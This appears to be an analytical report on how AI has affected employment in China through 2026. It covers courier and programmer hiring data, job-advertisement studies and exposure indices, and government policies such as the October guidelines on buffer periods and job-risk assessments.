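The Associated Press writes that food-delivery robots potentially threaten the livelihoods of "millions" of couriers. Meituan alone paid about 7.45 million riders in 2023, many of them part-time. The threat is still mostly a prediction. SF Intra-city, a large delivery company, had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles in 116 cities by August 2026, making over 50,000 trips a month, according to *无人配送车加速走向规模化* (2026), a promotional article. That is fewer than two trips a day per vehicle. In Shenzhen, the company uses them with riders to deliver group orders from KFC. One vehicle can carry many meals, so this may save several riders a journey, but it suits large orders to one address much better than single meals to separate homes.

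Sorting robots affect warehouse and postal centre workers, not delivery riders. Humanoid sorting robots are new, but conveyor belts and scanners had already automated much of this work. The Associated Press says the humanoid robots sort parcels only on a small scale.

None of these sources measures how many couriers, drivers or sorters have lost their jobs to machines. To measure this, a researcher would need to compare staffing, hours and pay at similar depots with and without vans, allowing for changes in the number of parcels.

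### Delivery as a fallback for office workers

Delivery is one of the few jobs that a dismissed programmer of 40 can start within days. Platforms don't require experience or apply the age-35 threshold. A courier in a big city earns about half as much as an average programmer, and the work is physically hard, but delivery work brings in money while someone looks for a better job.

Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks AI makes such moves more likely. He argues that earlier technological revolutions eventually created many new jobs, whereas AI starts by replacing relatively skilled workers, who can then only move down to less skilled jobs (quoted in 中国新闻周刊). He may be too pessimistic, because some programmers move into well-paid AI work. For those who can't, it matters a great deal whether less skilled jobs still exist.

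For people who take up delivery work, competition from other newcomers is for now a bigger problem than driverless vans. If 1% of the 8 million people in the software industry turned to delivery, there would be 80,000 more couriers, more than twice the number of jobs that driverless vans could have replaced by the middle of 2026. Translators and actors with too little work may also turn to delivery. If the number of couriers grows while the number of orders stays the same, each courier gets fewer orders, and platforms have less need to raise the fee they pay per order.

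The vans could take over more delivery work later. If their share of city delivery started at 1% and doubled every year, as the fleet nearly did in the year to mid-2026, it would pass 30% in five years. Growth that fast is far from certain, because each city sets its own rules on which roads the vans may use and there are still no national safety standards. In October the State Council also asked local governments to "exercise prudence" over AI in labour-intensive industries (Farquharson's translation in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, 2026). A programmer who loses a job at 40 can reasonably count on delivery work for the next year or two, but not until retirement.

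## What hiring, pay and job data show by autumn 2026

Chinese data up to autumn 2026 show weaker hiring for junior office work that AI can do, including some programming, but no collapse in demand for programmers. Some people think hiring is weaker because AI is already replacing workers. Others think business is slow and companies are attributing ordinary cost cuts to AI. Still others think companies are reorganising, eliminating old posts but moving much of the work to new ones.

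Each explanation implies a different pattern in hiring. If AI is replacing programmers, hiring should fall most in the work AI does best, and only once the tools are good enough. If companies are mostly citing AI for cuts they are making for other reasons, hiring should fall about as much in jobs that AI can't do. If companies are reorganising, advertisements for the old job titles should fall faster than demand for the tasks those jobs involved.

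Most of the evidence comes from job advertisements, which show what employers say they want but not whether they hired anyone or how many people left their jobs.

### Advertisements for programmers

The recruitment site Liepin counted 8.0% fewer new advertisements for traditional programming jobs in January to September 2026 than a year earlier, according to 中国新闻周刊. Its competitor Boss Zhipin reported that active advertisements for software engineers on its site were up 10.9% in the first four months of the year, according to Caixin's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026).

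Both figures could be right, because Liepin counted new advertisements and Boss Zhipin counted active ones. If employers post 8% fewer advertisements but leave each one open 20% longer, the number open at any time rises by about 10%. Programmers would then see more vacancies while companies hired fewer people. The job titles also differ, and Boss Zhipin's "software engineer" may include AI posts that Liepin leaves out of "traditional" programming. Hiring may also have worsened after April. If both sites covered the same market, advertisements would have had to fall by about 23% in the months from May to September to turn a 10.9% rise into an 8.0% fall.

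ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) uses a much larger collection, 743 million recruitment records from five platforms. The full Chinese version lists 188,635 advertisements for developers who use Java, a programming language common in business software, out of about 40 million for all occupations in January to April 2026. These advertisements' share of the total had fallen by 0.24 percentage points, or about a third, apparently since late 2023.

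Java's share of advertisements fell partly because those for couriers and delivery station managers grew to take up another 3.3% of the total, which reduced every other occupation's share. But that would have cut Java's share by only 3 or 4%. Renaming could explain more of the fall, because a job now advertised as "AI full-stack engineer" no longer counts as a Java vacancy, even if the work is all in Java.

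### What a rise of 789% can mean

By contrast, new AI-related job advertisements in the "new economy" (internet, cloud computing and similar industries) rose by 789.47% in January to July 2026 from a year earlier, according to figures from the recruitment platform Maimai reported by Xinhua. Xinhua doesn't say how many advertisements there were in the earlier period.

Without that number, no one can tell whether the new jobs make up for the lost ones. Suppose employers posted 100,000 advertisements for traditional programmers a year ago and now post 8% fewer, a loss of 8,000. The table shows how the result depends on the starting number of AI advertisements.

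| AI advertisements a year ago | Added by a 789% rise | Net change in all advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 789 | −7,211 |
| 1,000 | 7,895 | −105 |
| 10,000 | 78,947 | +70,947 |

To make up the loss, AI advertisements only needed to start at about 1% of the number for traditional programmers. Maimai's starting number was probably well above that. In July 2025 Maimai carried about 72,000 openings for AI work, from over a thousand employers, according to Jiemian News' *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles*. If that was the base, it carried about 640,000 AI openings in the first seven months of 2026, or 91,000 a month, compared with 47,000 a month for Java based on ShanghaiTech's figure.

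A total that large must include many jobs that a dismissed programmer couldn't or wouldn't take. Jiemian reports that non-technical AI jobs also multiplied in 2025. Employers across industries increasingly expect staff to use AI tools, so an advertisement for an ordinary product manager may count as AI-related because it mentions these tools.

Maimai's other figures also suggest that its definition of an AI job posting is loose or has changed. It reported a more than tenfold rise in these postings for January to July 2025. Caixin's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) reports that new AI postings in September 2025 were more than eleven times the year-earlier level. Yet *Demand for AI talent drives new employment opportunities, sectors* (Li, 2025) gives a rise of only 543% for January to October, to about 6.4 times the year-earlier level. These figures are unlikely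 to all describe the same count. Taken at face value, the January-to-July growth rates imply about 90 times as many AI postings in those months of 2026 as in the same months of 2024.

AI-related roles made up 26.2% of new-economy openings in January and February 2026, up from 2.3% a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026). If total openings stayed the same, openings for other roles fell by about a quarter. The total would have had to grow by 32% for those openings to hold steady. Many employers probably also added "AI" to advertisements for jobs they were already filling.

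Another recruitment site, Zhaopin, found much slower growth when it counted jobs at AI companies instead of jobs with AI in the description. In the first half of 2026, AI companies advertised 10.6% more jobs than a year earlier, and 24.8% more of them were recruiting, according to a summary on the trading site Webull. The average recruiting company was therefore advertising about 11% fewer jobs. New firms are often small, so this doesn't necessarily mean that established ones had slowed their hiring.

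### Pay in the old jobs and the new

Average advertised pay for Java developers was 17,300 yuan a month in early 2026, up 14.8%, according to ShanghaiTech University. Employers may still need fewer programmers, because the average could have risen if companies mainly stopped looking for juniors. For example, if a site carries 50 advertisements at 12,000 yuan and 50 at 20,000, and employers withdraw half of the lower-paid ones, the average rises from 16,000 to about 17,300 without anyone getting a raise.

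*大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响* (Liao, Guo and Zhao, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern at listed companies after Chinese language models came out in early 2023. For each standard deviation of AI exposure, an occupation's advertised pay rose by about 330 yuan a month relative to less exposed occupations. Employers also asked for 0.3 more years of schooling and 0.1 more years of experience.

Pay in AI jobs varies widely. Large-model engineers earn a median of 27,329 yuan a month, more than three times the median for AI data trainers, according to Jiemian News' *Nearly 30% of surveyed Chinese companies hiring AI graduates, 51job report says*. The median data trainer therefore earns about 9,000 yuan at most, some 40% less than the average programmer earned in 2024. Maimai's figures are much higher, with over half of its entry-level AI roles offering more than 50,000 yuan in 2025. They probably reflect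 a small group of companies competing for graduates of the best universities.

Even well-paid AI jobs may not stay easy to get. In mid-2025 there were five vacancies for every two candidates in search algorithms, but by December large numbers of job-seekers were moving into AI and competition had increased.

### What the official statistics can show

Official statistics don't show how many programmers have lost their jobs. The industry ministry's total of 8.09 million software employees dates from 2021 and includes people who aren't programmers, so even an updated total might not reveal a fall in programming jobs.

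Youth unemployment was high before coding agents were widespread. The official rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025, just after that year's graduates entered the job market, and fell to 17.3% by October. These figures cover all occupations. The statistics bureau counted about 33 million urban people of that age who were working or looking for work in 2023. If software companies hired 100,000 fewer graduates and none of them found other work, the rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the 1.6-point fall between August and October.

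The number of graduates also grows every year. The education ministry counted 12.22 million in 2025 and expected about 12.7 million in 2026, an increase of 3.9%. *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* (Li, 2026) reports that campus recruitment openings on Maimai rose by 3.56% in January to May. If Maimai is typical, which is doubtful because the site focuses on technology companies, there were about as many openings per graduate as the year before.

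Ekkehard Ernst, the chief macroeconomist of the International Labour Organization (ILO), thinks young people's difficulties are "mostly related to the current economic slowdown" and have less to do with AI. Yang quotes him in *AI ‘collusion’ forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots*. His view is a good reason not to use the national rate to measure AI's effect, but it doesn't show what happened in software, an industry too small to drive that rate.

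### An exposure index that peaked in 2019

Jiang Kaifeng, a professor of management at Peking University, and colleagues studied about 1.45 million job advertisements placed by publicly listed Chinese companies between 2016 and 2025. The average AI exposure of the advertised jobs peaked in 2019 and has mostly declined since. Finance had the highest exposure, followed by education, then software and information services. Transport and catering were near the bottom.

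The team used an index called AIOE, which the American researchers Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. It starts from 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity, listed in the US government's occupational database. Each ability *j* has a score *A*ⱼ for how closely it relates to what AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, can do. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of these scores:

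exposure = Σ *w*ⱼ*A*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

The weight *w*ⱼ is larger if the occupation needs more of the ability and relies on it more. If a job used only two abilities and depended three times as much on written comprehension (score 0.9) as on manual dexterity (score 0.1), its exposure would be (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 4, or 0.7. This wouldn't mean that AI could do 70% of the job or would replace 70% of the people in it, a point Jiang also makes about the index.

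In the standard version of the index, the scores stay fixed, so the yearly average changes only when employers advertise a different mix of jobs. Jiang suggests that the decline may mean companies are hiring less for work that AI has gradually become able to do. That is possible for recent years, but the decline began about three years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, although older kinds of AI may have contributed.

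The mix of job advertisements could have changed for many other reasons. In 2021, the tutoring ban hit the second most exposed industry, and internet companies began cutting back. The set of listed companies also changed, because Shanghai opened a new stock market for technology companies in 2019 and many manufacturers joined it. If 50 software advertisements each have an exposure of 0.8 and 50 factory advertisements each have an exposure of 0.4, the average is 0.60. Adding 25 factory advertisements lowers it to 0.56, even though the software companies are hiring as many people as before.

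To tie the decline to generative AI, the team would need to show that the decline sped up after 2022 at the same companies, and that the most exposed jobs fell faster than others within each company. An index based on tasks rather than abilities would also help, since none of the 52 abilities is programming. Peking University's AI and economics laboratory and Zhaopin published a task-based index for China in September 2025. It breaks an occupation into tasks, such as an electrician sketching where the wires should go.

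### Chinese studies with a comparison group

To help separate the effect of AI from a general slowdown, researchers check whether hiring for occupations in which AI can do much of the work diverged from hiring for other occupations after the technology arrived. Liao and colleagues did this with job advertisements from listed companies. *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* (He and Li, 2026) used the release of ChatGPT as the dividing line, and ShanghaiTech researchers followed hiring until April 2026.

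| Study | Advertisements | Comparison | Result for hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | More than 550,000, January 2022 to March 2024 | More and less exposed occupations | No clear change in the exposed occupations' share |
| He and Li | Online advertisements, 2022 to 2023 | Routine and non-routine occupations | Routine occupations shrank more |
| ShanghaiTech University | Online advertisements, late 2023 to April 2026 | The least exposed tenth of occupations | 2.6% fewer in early 2024, 30.1% in 2025, 16.9% in 2026 |

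Liao and colleagues estimated

*Y* = *β* × exposure × after + occupation effects + quarter effects,

where "after" is 0 until the first quarter of 2023 and 1 from then on. The occupation effects remove lasting differences between jobs, and the quarter effects remove anything that hits all jobs at once. For an occupation's share of advertisements, *β* was 0.047 with a standard error of 0.036, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Occupations in which AI mainly helps people gained share. Those in which it mainly substitutes for them stayed about level.

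Liao and colleagues describe this as no clear effect on total hiring, but they measured each occupation's share, not the total. If AI had led companies to hire 10% fewer people in every occupation, the shares would have stayed the same. Their data also stop in March 2024, when programmers were using assistants but coding agents hardly existed.

He and Li found larger changes over an even shorter period, especially in posts that required no experience and at private companies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other study, because listed companies are larger and include many state-owned firms that face pressure to keep hiring graduates.

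ShanghaiTech's study is the only one that reaches 2026. It used a language model to score every duty in the job advertisements from 0 to 1 by how much of its main output AI could speed up or take over. It then fitted a line relating the exposure scores of about 900 occupations to the changes in their shares of advertisements since the last four months of 2023. The slope was −0.16 in early 2024, −3.39 in 2025 and −1.24 in 2026. Java developers score 0.64 and lorry drivers 0.35. On the 2026 slope, that gap corresponds to a fall of about 30% in Java advertisements relative to driver advertisements.

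The university estimates that employers posted 13.59 million fewer job advertisements across the three periods than they would have if advertisements for exposed occupations had kept pace with those for the least exposed. It warns that this is a shift between occupations and shouldn't be read as a nationwide loss of jobs. A post that a company withdraws and advertises again under a new name also counts as a loss.

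This is the best evidence for replacement, because jobs that AI can do fared worse than jobs in the same economy that it can't do. But attributing the whole gap to AI has several problems.

The gap was largest in early 2025, before coding agents had spread, and it narrowed in 2026 even though they were by then far better and more common. In some groups of occupations, the 2025 shortfall was even larger than the share of work that AI could take over by ShanghaiTech's own measure. The university thinks employers panicked, cut too much and later hired some people back. Something other than AI may also have been holding back office jobs in 2025.

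The results also depend on the starting point. Hiring for exposed occupations rebounded strongly after the pandemic, with a slope of +2.67 between the start and end of 2023. The ShanghaiTech study starts after this rebound to exclude it, but that means measuring from a high point. If the two slopes can simply be added, exposed occupations still had a larger share of advertisements in early 2026 than in early 2023. But early 2023 isn't a fair baseline either, because office hiring was unusually weak then.

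On a second platform, the slopes were −1.44 in 2025 and −0.92 in 2026. These would give gaps of very roughly 14% and 13%, so most of the 2025 peak disappears. Exposed jobs lost ground on both platforms, but a gap somewhat above 10% in early 2026 seems more credible than the 30% gap in 2025.

### Jobs that shrink faster than their tasks

For each of 897 occupations, ShanghaiTech also compared the change in the occupation's share of advertisements with the change in demand for its tasks across all occupations. In the most exposed quarter, 56% of occupations had their share of advertisements shrink faster than demand for their tasks, compared with 33% of the rest.

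The clearest example is copywriting planners, whose share of job advertisements fell by about 84% while demand for the tasks they used to do fell by only about 16%. Companies still wanted the writing but had added it to other jobs. The method can also identify declines that have little to do with AI, such as that of lorry drivers, whose share fell by more than 60% while demand for their tasks rose.

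Reorganisation describes what is happening in software fairly well, as companies have been merging front-end, back-end and testing jobs. Outside programming, Jiang has also seen some companies combine the jobs of selling, installing, adjusting and repairing equipment into one "problem solution engineer". Xinhua reports that China's official list of occupations now includes people who operate generative AI systems.

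But many people can still lose their jobs when companies reorganise. A company that merges three posts into one creates one new job title and removes three old ones. Lü Weifeng of the software association warned that new jobs may not replace old ones one for one, and this is the simplest way that can happen. The people who lose their jobs may also not qualify for the new ones. A tester who loses a routine job can't move straight into a post that requires software architecture skills and five years in insurance.

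The new jobs may also be less secure. In *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, Liu, Zhang and Tian studied online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024. When a company's AI exposure was one standard deviation higher, the share of its vacancies for flexible workers, such as temporary or outsourced staff, was 1.13 percentage points higher. These companies advertised fewer full-time jobs and more flexible jobs for people with little education or experience. The researchers think AI had made some tasks simple enough to give to cheaper workers. For programmers, this would mean more jobs like the ones contractors in Hangzhou lost in March.

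### Young workers, older workers and women

The evidence is most consistent for entry-level workers. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, says employers are holding back on entry-level hiring, but AI isn't causing mass layoffs of existing staff (Caixin, *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, 2026). The World Economic Forum also found AI's effect more visible among young workers and people entering the job market, though its report covers the whole world (Xinhua, *Summer Davos weighs future of work as AI redraws career map*, 2026).

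ShanghaiTech's figures show a steep difference. The table gives how much a job's share of advertisements changes with each standard-deviation increase in AI exposure, within groups of jobs that ask for similar experience or offer similar pay.

| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years' experience | −22% |
| 5 to 10 years' experience | −5% |
| 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month | −27% |
| 12,000 to 20,000 yuan a month | +14% |
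| More than 50,000 yuan a month | +21% |

The average programmer earned 15,302 yuan in 2024, which falls in a pay band where jobs exposed to AI grew. This suggests that the typical programmer was at less risk than a clerk or a junior worker in a cheap city.

A company can want more experienced programmers and still refuse to interview a 40-year-old. Someone who starts work at 22 has five to ten years' experience between the ages of 27 and 32, below the age-35 threshold, so demand for that experience doesn't mean older programmers are safe.

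A 2025 report on job mismatch by researchers at Peking University and Zhaopin covers 1.62 million pairings of applicants with jobs on Zhaopin from 2021 to July 2025. In the applications most likely to lead to a job, nearly 60% of people had more education than the employer asked for. This was most common among those aged 16 to 24 and 45 or over. The mismatch had worsened in recent years, but a weak job market alone would push people to apply for lower-level jobs.

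In the International Labour Organization's 2025 global index, 4.7% of women's jobs were in the group most exposed to generative AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. Much of this group is clerical work, such as typing, record-keeping and handling routine enquiries, and women hold more of these jobs. The estimates are global and measure exposure, so they don't mean that women are losing jobs at twice the rate of men.

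They also provide little information about programmers, most of whom are men. Women in Chinese software companies may be more exposed if they more often work in testing, customer support or content operations. Checking this would require payroll or social insurance records broken down by sex and occupation, because job advertisements don't record who was hired.

### The employers who blame AI

The economist Cai Fang cited an OECD survey to argue that AI had caused few layoffs so far. According to 中国新闻周刊, the survey covered 8,000 employers in 14 countries. Among companies that had adopted AI, 11% had cut jobs, and 9% of those blamed AI, which works out to about 1% of all adopters.

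The survey doesn't include China. The OECD's description lists 13 countries, and the survey covered employers in 11 of them but only workers in Belgium and Poland. The description puts the number of employers at more than 8,000, which matches Cai, but doesn't include the 11% or 9% figures.

The 1% is also a share of companies, not jobs, so ten large firms out of 1,000 could cut more jobs than the other 990 created. The Chinese data show the most change in graduate hiring, and a company that stops hiring graduates might not count as having cut jobs.

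NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* also reports small effects on employment so far in rich countries. In its survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of companies had adopted AI. These results make it less likely that AI adoption always leads quickly to layoffs, but they can't show how a Chinese internet company behaves when it has far cheaper models and many outsourced staff.

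Jiang thinks some employers exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, a practice known as AI-washing. Among foreign cases, Jiang found layoffs that companies presented as part of an AI transformation but that probably had more to do with poor business, reorganisation or staff planning.

Ordinary business reasons explain many of the cuts in China too, even if employers there have legal reasons to keep quiet about AI. Jiang's team also found that reports of AI layoffs mostly concern a few large companies, while many small and medium-sized ones use AI only here and there or not at all. If those smaller companies are also hiring fewer junior programmers, the slowdown is a more likely cause than AI. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of junior hiring at the two groups of companies.

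The public can also exaggerate job losses from AI. In autumn 2026 a story spread online that the famous chilli sauce maker Lao Gan Ma had cut its pepper sorters from more than 600 to 48 after installing AI inspection. The company said through its hotline that the story was false.

AI-washing can't explain everything, though. A company that falsely blames AI for its layoffs still has no reason to spare its drivers and experienced engineers while it stops hiring beginners for routine screen work. An ordinary slump would hit beginners too, because it is easier not to hire people than to dismiss them, but it would not so easily explain why jobs exposed to AI did worse than other jobs at the same level of experience.

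### Cai Fang's quiet period

Cai said in October 2026 that the national figures didn't yet show a clear shock to employment from AI, but that signs of one had appeared at individual companies. He called this "a brief quiet period". AI is changing so fast that companies can't tell what they will need, so they are hiring fewer people from outside and avoiding layoffs for now, but they don't know what to train their existing staff for.

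Employers leaving vacancies unfilled fits the evidence on entry-level hiring better than sudden mass replacement does. It also fits the law, which makes it expensive to dismiss someone over AI, while leaving a job unfilled costs nothing. It would also explain why people who already have jobs are so anxious when the overall figures look fairly stable.

A company can shed many jobs without layoffs. If 10% of its programmers leave each year and it replaces only half of them, the team shrinks by 5% a year and is 14% smaller after three years.

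A wave of dismissals is much less certain. Cai expects the pressure to grow because AI starts with relatively skilled work. But some companies may find that they cut too far, as ShanghaiTech believes they did in 2025. Jiang points to IBM, which plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026 and give beginners more work with customers and less routine work. Jiang argues that a company that hires no juniors today will have trouble in three to five years finding managers who know the business. That argument is strong for the industry as a whole, but a single company can hope to hire people a competitor has trained. If enough companies do this, there will be too few experienced programmers, even while many of this year's graduates can't find their first job.

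## Government measures to soften job losses, June to December 2026

In January 2026, the labour ministry was already drafting a document on AI's effect on jobs, as Li reported in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026). The document took nearly nine months to appear. In the meantime, the State Council and the industry ministry each published a plan covering both AI and employment. The government kept its AI Plus adoption targets and added job protection as a second aim.

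### The employment plan of June

The State Council's five-year employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), has 32 tasks and covers groups from migrant workers to army veterans. Its minimum goal is to avoid the risk of mass unemployment. The task on AI mostly aims to create work through start-ups and new kinds of jobs in which people and machines work together. Near the end, the State Council promises precautions, including research on AI's effect on jobs and a better system for spotting and handling the risks. Regions that can afford it may set up a reserve fund.

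The State Council also promised to assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and to be careful with any policy that would clearly reduce it. A policy of spreading coding agents to thousands of software companies would seem an obvious one to assess.

In the plan, the State Council wanted the software industry to move upmarket and attract more skilled people. It wanted to keep employment stable in other industries, namely textiles and other light industry, exporting and construction.

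According to Zhang Ying (张颖), a commentator for the *Internet Law Review*, the plan also sets a target of 10 million subsidised training places a year (*人工智能就业风险审查*, 2026). Software companies employ about 1% of China's workforce, so their proportional share would be about 100,000 places a year.

Another of the plan's tasks, removing discrimination and unreasonable restrictions in hiring, could matter more to a dismissed programmer of 40. The State Council wants employers to set conditions according to what a job needs, and few programming jobs need someone under 35. But the plan doesn't mention age limits or specify any consequence for employers that keep them.

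In July the labour ministry followed with its own five-year plan. Caixin Global's *China Pivots Labor Strategy to Focus on Re-Employing 25 Million Urban Jobless* (2026) describes the plan as moving away from targets for the gross number of new jobs. The change is sensible because that number can be high even when many people are losing theirs.

### Coding tools for 20,000 companies

The industry ministry published its "AI + software" plan on 11 September. The first of its six areas is software development, which the ministry wants to shift from writing code by hand to people and AI working together, according to *Legal Daily*'s *工业和信息化部印发《“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案》* (2026). By 2028, the ministry wants AI coding tools to reach 20,000 software companies above its size threshold, roughly half of the more than 38,000 it counted in 2023. It also wants 100 projects to upgrade software companies with AI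 and 100 model applications of agent software, according to Yicai.

The sixth area includes the promise of employment-friendly development, alongside technical standards and security. The employment promise has three main parts, according to Xinhua. The ministry will guide companies to organise work around people and AI working together, expand employment through new businesses such as agent software, and assess AI's effect on software jobs while improving the response to risks.

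The two aims conflict because only one has a numerical target and a deadline. Suppose a company with 100 programmers installs a coding agent, finds that 73 can do the same work, and lays off the other 27. That company counts towards the 20,000 target just as much as one that keeps all 100. Officials can report progress on adoption every quarter, but they have no jobs target to report against.

Zhu Min, of the official research institute that took part in the ministry's press conference, gave a reason the aims might be compatible. He argued that faster software development spreads along the supply chain, so other industries get AI applications sooner. If hospitals and factories order much more software because it has become cheaper, programmers stay busy. But if coding becomes much faster within a year or two, demand is unlikely to keep up. Some of the extra software would also replace workers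 at those hospitals and factories.

The assessment could at least show whether the number of programmers is rising or falling, but the ministry would need a count from before AI tools spread, which the published workforce figures don't provide. The China Software Industry Association has offered to help. It knows the industry well, but it represents employers, so social insurance records would be a better basis for the assessment than its members' reports.

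### What the October guidelines oblige anyone to do

The State Council's General Office published the guidelines on 23 October, as document 29 of 2026. The full text, *国务院办公厅关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), contains 18 tasks. The General Office addressed it to provincial governments and national ministries, and told labour and planning departments to coordinate the work. Zhang Ying points out that the document is neither a law nor a regulation and creates no new duties for companies. It mainly guides officials in using their existing powers and budgets, though judges may also take note of it.

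The wording differs a good deal from one measure to the next.

| Measure | How binding it is | Who acts | Money and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment buffer period | Encouraged only | Companies | None mentioned |
| Job-risk assessment of AI projects | An instruction for projects under market-access review that could hit jobs hard; otherwise "in light of actual conditions" | Officials reviewing the project | No budget, and no stated result if the risk is high |
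| Career advice, training, job referrals and start-up support | An instruction, for workers who meet the conditions | Local employment services | No new sum |
| Unemployment benefit | Repeats an existing legal duty | Unemployment insurance authorities | Paid from the existing insurance fund |
| Surveys of AI's effect on jobs | An instruction | Government departments, not named | No budget, deadline or duty to publish |

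The General Office did name funding sources for other tasks. Qualifying AI companies can get special loans meant for employers that keep or add staff, and state investment funds are to back AI businesses. The guidelines are therefore more specific about financing companies that create AI jobs than about supporting people who lose other jobs.

### The unemployment buffer period

In its guidelines, the General Office encourages companies "to explore" a buffer period when they introduce AI on a large scale. Companies would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. *Beijing News* (新京报) notes in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) that the guidelines don't set the length of the period or the wage during it. They don't define "large scale" either.

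*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026), a Caixin report, correctly describes the guidelines as urging companies to give notice. The machine-written digest beside the report incorrectly describes notice as a requirement.

A woman surnamed Guo translated and checked subtitles for short dramas in Guangdong, at first correcting AI output. Then her company gave the checking to AI as well and abolished her post. She had to negotiate her own buffer period, one month in which she could keep working while she looked for another job. The law already requires 30 days' notice, or a month's pay instead, for several kinds of dismissal, so a buffer period as short as Guo's would add little unless it came with training or a job opening.

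Yuchen, who had worked in customer service at JD.com for nearly ten years, was able to move into an open job training the company's customer-service AI. He knows what customers ask, which helps him find the AI's mistakes. JD.com told reporters that it had moved thousands of customer-service staff into upgraded roles over about two years. A small software company with one product can't offer that many openings.

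Whether a company would volunteer depends partly on whether it expects workers to contest a dismissal or accept severance. For the programmer with five years' service and a salary of 25,000 yuan a month, a three-month buffer followed by an agreed departure at the normal severance rate would cost 200,000 yuan, and the company would get some work in return. Losing an unlawful-dismissal case would cost 250,000 yuan. But if the programmer would sign at once for 125,000 yuan, the buffer would cost the company an extra 75,000 yuan.

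Zhang Ying also sees a perverse incentive for companies to hide AI's role in dismissals. Courts have ruled that adopting AI doesn't justify a dismissal, so a company that gives AI as the reason is in a worse legal position than one that cites poor performance or a reorganisation. If a company warns staff in writing in March that an AI agent will take over certain posts, that warning could be the best evidence for a worker who contests a dismissal in June.

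However, the employers in Guangzhou and Yantai lost partly because they had offered no training or had not negotiated seriously, and a company with a proper buffer period would have better records on both. A buffer seems to help the employer if most people end up in new posts, but it may hurt the employer if the period ends in dismissals anyway. Companies that already know they want fewer people therefore have the least reason to offer one.

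The lawyer in the Hangzhou case, Jiang Xiaotong, wants the notice to state which posts the company plans to change with AI, how much and when. Jiang Kaifeng, the Peking University professor, told 中国新闻周刊 that the decision to start a buffer period should draw on several kinds of information, not just what companies declare. He also warned against applying one standard to every industry and against assuming that a company that spends more on AI will cut jobs. Using several kinds of information would deal with part of Zhang's problem, since a labour bureau could notice that a company's insured workforce was shrinking even if the company never mentioned AI.

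None of these versions helps a graduate whom a company would have hired two years ago but would not hire now, because there is no affected employee to warn. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at a state labour institute, told *Beijing News* that companies may adjust by freezing recruitment or adding fewer posts.

### Assessing a project before it starts

The job-risk assessment is more strongly worded, but it covers fewer cases than the headlines suggest. It is compulsory only for AI projects "in the field of market access" that could seriously harm employment. Market access normally concerns businesses that need official permission to operate, so a driverless taxi service might qualify. An internet company needs no permission to give its programmers a coding agent, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply. The government hasn't published a list of industries or a threshold for serious harm, and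 *Beijing News* warns against reading the measure as a new approval step for every AI project.

Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had tried something similar with major investment projects of all kinds, and had assessed 13 projects by the end of November 2025. The developer submits an estimate of the effect on jobs. The county's labour department then examines the number and stability of the jobs, the pay and the workers' protection, and can bring in outside experts.

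In one project, the assessors found that the AI data-modelling jobs would need workers from outside the county, so officials began planning training. They postponed another project, a platform for managing scattered electricity sources, partly because it would support too few local jobs.

This shows that an assessment can stop a project. But the county estimated how many jobs a new project would bring, which is easier than estimating how many it would remove elsewhere. If a company in Tiantai sold an AI tool that replaced accountants in Shanghai, the county would record only the new jobs at the company.

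### Help after losing a job

The guidelines promise employment services to workers "affected by" AI replacement who meet the conditions. As in court, this effect is hard to prove because employers rarely mention AI in dismissal letters. If the employment office asks for proof, a programmer whose letter gives "reorganisation" as the reason may not qualify for AI-specific support, but would still have access to general services for the unemployed.

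According to *Beijing News*, to qualify for unemployment benefit a person must have paid into the insurance fund for at least a year, lost their job involuntarily, and registered as unemployed and looking for work. The fund also pays recipients' basic health insurance. After five years of contributions, benefit can last up to 18 months.

For unemployment insurance, a worker who accepts a severance agreement counts as having lost the job involuntarily if the employer proposed it, so programmers have reason to check what the agreement says before signing. A worker who resigns after weeks of pressure may get nothing, and graduates who have never had a job have not paid into the insurance.

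The benefit is usually below the local minimum wage, so it replaces little of a programmer's income. Shanghai's minimum, one of the highest in the country, rose to 2,740 yuan a month in July 2025, less than a fifth of the average programmer's pay in 2024. Under the October guidelines, officials should pay the benefit promptly and in full, but the guidelines don't raise it.

Compensation also doesn't replace a lost job. Zhou, who won compensation in Hangzhou, still hadn't found a comparable job more than a year later despite his experience in the AI business, according to Zhang Ying.

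### What this leaves for programmers

China's guidelines on AI and jobs call most clearly for slower AI adoption in labour-intensive industries. The government should carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI use in those industries, as translated in Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Under the guidelines, companies should give priority to using AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous.

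Chinese officials usually use "labour-intensive" to mean clothing factories and other light industry, and the June plan uses it that way. An economist could argue that the term also covers software, since wages make up much of the cost of writing it. The September plan tells software companies to adopt AI faster. The priority for dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs doesn't steer AI away from programming or protect programmers, because programming is neither dangerous nor short of applicants.

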